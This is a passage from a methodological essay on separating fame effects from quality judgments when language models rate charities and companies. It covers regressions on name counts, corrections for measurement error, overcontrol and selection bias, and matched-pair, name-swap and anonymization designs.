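Size could be annual spending for a charity or revenue for a company. "Cause" is a separate constant for each cause, such as health or animal welfare, and companies would have a constant for each sector. The coefficient b₂ measures the rating effect. If b₂ is 0.3 on a 10-point scale, a charity with 100,000 mentions scores 0.9 points higher than an otherwise similar one with 100 mentions. Some experts may consider size a merit, so the researcher should report b₂ with and without size in the model.

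The separate regression for the confidence effect uses the standard deviation of each organization's repeated scores:

spread = c₀ + c₁ · log₁₀(mentions) + c₂ · distance of average score from midpoint + c₃ · expert rating + c₄ · log₁₀(size) + c₅ · age + cause + error

A negative c₁ means that the model scores famous names more consistently. The distance term is necessary because scores near the end of a scale have little room to vary. On a scale from 1 to 10, the maximum standard deviation is 2.1 for scores that average 9.5 and 4.5 for scores that average 5.5. Without this term, a model that only rated famous charities higher would also appear to score them more consistently. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which studies how language models score companies' earnings calls, also treats the dispersion of scores as a variable alongside company size and the number of analysts.

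To capture a knowledge effect, the regression for scores must also include the expert rating multiplied by the log count. This term allows the effect of quality on scores to vary with name frequency. In the earlier invented example, where the model started every charity at 6, each extra point of quality added 0.9 points to a household name's score and 0.2 to a small charity's.

The extra term makes the effect of fame depend on the expert rating, which changes what b₂ means. In the example, knowledge alone raises the scores of famous charities that deserve more than 6, lowers the scores of those that deserve less, and makes no difference at 6. The researcher can find this default score by asking the model to rate invented names, then estimate the effect of fame for charities whose expert rating corresponds to it. A clear advantage for famous names at that rating would be hard to explain by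 knowledge alone.

Pairwise choices need a different regression. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang used a related method for a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. They added differences in length and formatting to a Bradley–Terry model to remove the advantage of writing long answers from each chatbot's score. GPT-4o-mini then dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

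That works because a chatbot's answers vary in length. An organization's name count is the same in every comparison, so the data can't divide its success between its own score and an advantage from fame. The researcher has to replace the separate scores with measured properties:

log-odds of A over B = b₀ + b₁ · (expert rating of A − expert rating of B) + b₂ · log₁₀(mentions of A / mentions of B) + …

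The omitted terms are the differences in size, age and cause. Chan and colleagues' regression for country areas has the same form but uses true area instead of the expert rating.

Malthouse and colleagues' study is the closest published precedent. It related the prominence of 82 brands in language models' recommendations to product category and five measures of visibility. Search interest was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 1.06, followed by news mentions at 0.58. Online conversation, advertising and Wikipedia page views had no statistically significant effect of their own. Search interest was measured by searches for a brand together with its category, so it is closer to fame within a topic than to general fame.

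The study's visibility measures overlap so much that a single common factor accounts for 58% of their total variation, which makes the separate coefficients unstable. Name count, size and age would probably overlap in the same way for charities, and the sampling grid only partly solves this. The regression also includes no expert rating or other measure of product quality. People may search more for better brands, so the coefficients can't be evidence of a rating effect.

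### A worked example

Suppose a researcher finds these correlations in a sample of charities (the numbers are invented):

- model score and expert rating: 0.40
- model score and log name count: 0.60
- expert rating and log name count: 0.30

Some of the 0.40 may arise because both the model and the experts rate famous charities higher. A *partial correlation* removes this part. It is the correlation between what is left of the model's scores after predicting them from the counts and what is left of the expert ratings after doing the same:

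r = (0.40 − 0.60 × 0.30) / √((1 − 0.60²) × (1 − 0.30²))

If fame were the only connection between the model and the experts, their ratings would have a correlation of 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. Subtracting this from the observed correlation of 0.40 leaves 0.22, and dividing by √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.30²)) ≈ 0.763 gives a partial correlation of about 0.29.

This calculation treats the count as a perfect measure of exposure. Suppose instead that its *reliability* is 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in the log counts reflects real differences in exposure and the rest is random error. Random error weakens every correlation with the count by a factor of √0.7, or 0.837, so the researcher divides by that factor:

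- model score and true exposure: 0.60 / 0.837 = 0.717
- expert rating and true exposure: 0.30 / 0.837 = 0.359

Fame alone would now produce a correlation of 0.717 × 0.359 = 0.257. The corrected partial correlation is

r = (0.40 − 0.257) / √((1 − 0.717²) × (1 − 0.359²)) = 0.143 / 0.651 ≈ 0.22

The result depends heavily on the reliability:

| Reliability of the count | Partial correlation of model and expert |
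|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.45 | 0 |

A sample of 100 charities would also leave a lot of sampling error. The 95% confidence interval around the uncorrected 0.29 would run from about 0.10 to 0.46.

### Why a noisy measure leaves confounding behind

Controlling for the name count means comparing charities with the same count. If the count is noisy, some of those charities are still more widely mentioned than others. The model and the experts both tend to rate the better-known ones higher, so some of their agreement is still due to fame.

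*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise in hot weather, and in one simulated summer they correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. The false link remained statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 such simulations.

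A larger sample makes this kind of error more likely, because the leftover correlation becomes easier to detect. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, both measures have a reliability of 0.8, which is good by the standards of psychology, and the true correlations are 0.3. With 3,000 observations, a researcher would wrongly find an independent effect 16% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With a reliability of 0.4, the error rate is 48%.

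When testing whether fame affects ratings, noise in the expert rating does the most damage, because that rating stands in for quality. In the worked example, the partial correlation between the model's scores and the counts, controlling for the expert rating, is 0.55. If the expert rating measures quality poorly, this is weaker evidence that fame raises scores than it appears, because famous charities could also be better in ways that the rating misses.

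Expert ratings can be very noisy. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the average correlation between panelists ranged from 0.23 to 0.51 across four British funding calls. If charity experts agreed as well as the most consistent of these panels, correcting for the noise would lower the 0.55 only to 0.49, but if they agreed only as well as the least consistent, it would lower it to 0.16. The 0.55 could therefore be a large rating effect or mostly leftover differences in quality, and the researcher needs at least two independent expert ratings per charity to judge which.

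Noise in the expert rating also makes a model's agreement with experts look weaker than it is. In the grants study, Gemma's scores correlated with the panelists' at 0.18 and 0.19 in the two calls where panelists agreed most, but at only 0.08 and 0.12 in the other two. In the worked example, correcting for an expert reliability of 0.5 as well as the noisy count would raise the partial correlation from 0.22 to 0.34. Correcting only one of the two measures could therefore move the estimate in the wrong direction.

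A structural equation model can make both corrections at once. It treats exposure and quality as hidden quantities, each with several imperfect measurements, and estimates the measurement noise together with the effects. For exposure, the measurements could be counts from different corpora. infini-gram offers 13 searchable indexes, but some cover nearly the same text, so their close agreement would make the counts look more reliable than they are. Counts from different indexes would also share false matches for names that are ordinary words, such as "Target" or "Shell".

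These corrections assume that errors are random, but errors in name counts often aren't, because a shared name such as "Phoenix" can inflate both an organization's count and its score. A reliability figure can't correct for that, so checking the matches by hand helps more than using a more elaborate formula.

### When endorsements create the mentions

Controlling for name frequency can be a mistake even when the count is perfect. When an evaluator endorses a good charity, the endorsement can produce mentions from which a model learns about the charity's quality. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, call a variable in the middle of a causal chain like this a mediator. Controlling for it blocks part of the effect the researcher wants to measure, an error known as *overcontrol bias*.

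An evaluator can increase both a charity's fame and its size, as GiveWell did for the Against Malaria Foundation. GiveWell ranked the charity first at the end of 2011, and the recommendation brought it more than $10 million over the next two years (GiveWell, 2014). GiveWell stopped recommending it in late 2013 because it doubted how quickly the charity could use more money. That decision also produced new pages about the charity. Giving What We Can explained its disagreement in *Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation* (2013), and the development blog Devpolicy discussed the change in *World's best development NGO knocked off its perch* (2013). GiveWell later made its largest grant ever through the charity, $276 million for about 92 million malaria nets, so controlling for the charity's size could also remove some of the effect of its quality.

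Whether the same regression gives a sound answer therefore depends on the question. Controlling for the expert rating is correct when testing whether frequent mention raises scores, because quality influences both mentions and scores. Controlling for mentions can mislead when measuring how well the model tracks quality, because it removes some of what the model learned from endorsements. In the worked example, the unadjusted 0.40 includes any shared preference for fame, while the corrected 0.22 may leave out real information about quality. Reporting both is better than presenting either as the true agreement.

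A researcher can partly separate out mentions that come from endorsements by counting how often a charity's name appears near "GiveWell" and subtracting that count from the total. If the corpus records dates, the researcher can instead count only pages written before the first endorsement. Both methods will miss pages that repeat GiveWell's conclusion without naming GiveWell or giving a date.

A cleaner solution is to use expert judgments made after the model's training data ends, as Lu and colleagues did. GPT-4o's training data ended three months before the first conference they studied, and the journals' decisions came over the following two years. When asked whether each paper had been published, the model answered "don't know" for 90% of them. The researchers also controlled for the authors' university, publication record and editorial experience, which together are a reasonable stand-in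 for fame. A paper that the model scored one standard deviation higher was still 44% more likely to be published, so neither memorized decisions nor the authors' standing seems to explain the agreement between the model and the journals.

An equivalent study of charities would use organizations that GiveWell or another evaluator rated for the first time after the model's training ended. There may be few such charities, and most would probably be obscure, so the study would be a better test of the model's judgment than of the effect of fame.

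### When experts also favor famous organizations

If experts favor famous organizations too, controlling for their ratings hides some of the model's bias, because the regression measures only how much more the model favors fame than the experts do. Suppose every tenfold increase in mentions adds 0.5 points to both the experts' rating and the model's score, whatever the charity's quality. Two charities with the same expert rating then get the same model score, and b₂ is zero even though the model favors fame. If the same increase adds 0.8 points to the model's score and 0.5 to the experts' rating, b₂ is 0.3.

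Academic reviewing shows that this concern is realistic. Lu and colleagues cite studies in which authors' standing and connections affected editorial decisions. They also cite a study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) in which some models rated papers higher when a prominent author's name was on them. The effect may be larger for university rankings that count reputation than for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates. A researcher could compare b₂ using two expert ratings, one that considers reputation and one that doesn't.

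### Which organizations have ratings

Experts don't randomly choose which organizations to rate. Devpolicy reported that GiveWell recommended three charities out of more than 240 it had reviewed, which were already a small selection. A study of recommended charities alone would have almost no variation in quality. If the model and expert ratings correlated at 0.40 across all charities, a sample whose expert ratings varied half as much would show a correlation of about 0.21.

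Selection can also create a link between fame and quality where none exists. Suppose there are 100 charities, 25 in each combination of famous or obscure and good or bad, so fame and quality are unrelated. If evaluators rate only charities that are famous or show promising results, they never rate the 25 obscure, bad ones. Every obscure charity they rate is good, but only half the famous ones are. A model that judged quality perfectly would then seem biased against fame.

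Cinelli and colleagues describe a medical case of the same problem. Babies born to smokers have higher mortality than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight, those born to smokers have lower mortality. When a nonsmoker's baby has a low birth weight, something else must have caused it, such as a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking. The reversal therefore doesn't mean that smoking protects babies. Likewise, an obscure charity that got an evaluator's attention probably had something other than fame to recommend it.

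Controlling for the expert rating would remove this distortion if the rating measured quality exactly, but a noisy rating would leave some of it. It is better to commission ratings for a random sample of organizations, including obscure ones that no evaluator has reviewed. This is expensive for charities but more practical for news outlets.

### Regression, matched pairs, name swaps and anonymized profiles

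Regression is one way to account for fame. Other methods rely on different assumptions, so agreement between two methods is more convincing than a larger sample analyzed with only one.

| Method | What it isolates | What it assumes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | The link between name count and score among organizations with similar expert ratings, size, age and cause | The measures are accurate, and no omitted factor affects both count and score | Unmeasured differences, such as the tone of news coverage |
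| Matched pairs | The model's preference between two similar organizations | The two differ only in fame | Organizations without a match, such as the Red Cross |
| Name swap | The effect of a new name on an unchanged description | The name fits the description | Whether frequency or learned facts and opinions cause the effect |
| Anonymized profile | The model's judgment of the description alone | The model can't identify the organization, and hiding names affects all scores equally | Useful context that the name provides |

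In a matched-pairs test, the researcher chooses two similar organizations, one of them much more widely mentioned, and asks the model which is better. They might be two health charities with the same expert rating and similar budgets and ages. Over many pairs, an unbiased model should pick the more famous one about half the time. Unlike a simple regression, this method doesn't assume that fame has the same effect at every level. Lehmann and colleagues use similar logic in their balanced subset, but warn that it controls only for the influences they measured.

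Matching charities on a noisy expert rating also leaves a difference in the ratings they deserve. Suppose famous charities deserve 7 on average, obscure ones deserve 5, and the expert rating has a reliability of 0.5. A famous charity rated 6 is below its group's average, partly because of rating error, so the best estimate of what it deserves is 6.5. The best estimate for an obscure charity with the same rating is 5.5, because error probably raised its rating. A model that picked the famous charity as the better of the two would usually be right.

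*Poorly Measured Confounders* (2023) describes a check for such differences, called a balancing test. Researchers often add a suspected confounder to the regression as a control, but a noisy one may barely change the result. Testing whether the confounder itself differs with the variable of interest is generally more sensitive. In a study of matched charities, the researcher could leave a second evaluator's rating out of the matching and check whether the famous charities in the pairs score higher on it. If they do, the matching has failed to equalize quality.

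Name swaps avoid the problem because the researcher decides which name goes with which description. If each of 20 descriptions appears with the same 50 real names, the quality of the description can't be related to fame. The researcher can then fit a separate constant for each description and a coefficient for the log of the name count. Li and colleagues' method for pairwise choices also works here, because the name count varies while the description stays the same.

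The number of names limits what such a study can show, however many prompts it uses. With only five names, a scandal at one organization could decide the result. Even with 50, frequent names may also have better reputations, so the coefficient on frequency combines the effect of frequency with the effect of what the model has learned about the organizations. Controlling for each organization's expert rating would remove part of the effect of what the model has learned.

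Comparing named and anonymized profiles tests whether the model's existing knowledge helps or hurts. If adding the names brings the scores closer to the experts' ratings, the names probably supply useful information. If adding them raises famous organizations' scores without bringing them closer to the experts' ratings, a rating effect is more likely. To find the profiles that hiding the name changed most, a researcher could use Wu and colleagues' *anonymization gap*, the distance between a document's anonymized score and the score expected from its original version. The measure requires no outcome data, and anonymized scores with large gaps were less accurate in their tests. The researcher could set aside profiles with large gaps and check whether the conclusion about fame still holds.

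No single method isolates the effect of name frequency in a model that is already trained. A reasonable study would first run the regression on real organizations to see whether there is a problem, then swap names to test whether the name itself causes it.

### Counting evaluative mentions

A total name count weighs a donation link, a news report and a detailed evaluation equally. The researcher should also count mentions near evaluative words, which are probably closer to what a model uses when it judges quality. In infini-gram, the query "Oxfam AND effective OR transparent OR wasteful" finds places where "Oxfam" appears near any of the three words, because the tool applies OR before AND. The user can raise the maximum distance between the terms from 100 tokens to 1,000.

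There is some evidence from medicine that such counts are informative. *Counting Clues* (2025) ranks possible diagnoses by how often each disease's name appears near the patient's symptoms in open training data. On exam questions about diagnosis, this method was about as accurate as language models trained on the same text, even though it treated "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" as unrelated terms. A rough word list may therefore be useful. Combining the method with a model's answers raised accuracy in both comparisons, though one gain was not statistically significant. This suggests that the models were not just reproducing the counts.

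Nearby words don't show whether a passage is favorable. A search for "Oxfam" near "transparent" matches both "Oxfam is transparent" and "Oxfam is not transparent." Infini-gram can return the matching documents, so the researcher could take a few hundred per organization and have a language model label each as praise, criticism or neither, with a human check. The regression would then include total mentions, evaluative mentions, and the balance of praise and criticism, calculated as Ceron and colleagues did for political issues.

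If the coefficient on total mentions falls to near zero when the other two variables are added to the regression, the content of the mentions explains the scores better than their number does. If it stays the same, frequency alone is a more plausible cause. A partial fall is harder to interpret because total and evaluative mentions will overlap a lot and both counts will contain errors.

### Interpreting the results

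The table covers the most likely patterns, assuming that the sample includes famous organizations with low expert ratings and that the researcher has considered noise in both the counts and the ratings.

| Result | Rating effect | Confidence effect | Knowledge effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores rise with name count at every level of expert rating, including the lowest | Supported | Not tested | Can't explain the result alone |
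| Scores rise with name count for highly rated organizations and fall for poorly rated ones | Not supported | Not tested | Supported |
| Repeated scores vary less for frequent names, but average scores don't change with name count | Not supported | Supported | Possible, if scores also follow expert ratings more closely |
| Frequent names are at both ends of a pairwise ranking and rare names are in the middle | Not supported | Supported if the order of the frequent names doesn't match the experts' | Supported if the order matches |
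| More frequent names get higher scores on the same descriptions | Supported, unless the names' reputations explain it | Not tested | Possible, if the names' real expert ratings explain the difference |
| Showing the name brings famous organizations' scores closer to expert ratings | Not supported | Not tested | Supported |
| Hiding the name lowers famous and obscure organizations' scores equally | Not supported | Not tested | Not supported |
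| The link between name count and score disappears after adding the balance of praise and criticism | Weakened, since content matters more than frequency | Not tested | Possible, if the balance matches expert ratings |
| Neither average scores nor their spread changes with name count | Not supported, unless experts favor fame equally | Not supported | Still possible, if scores follow expert ratings more closely for frequent names |
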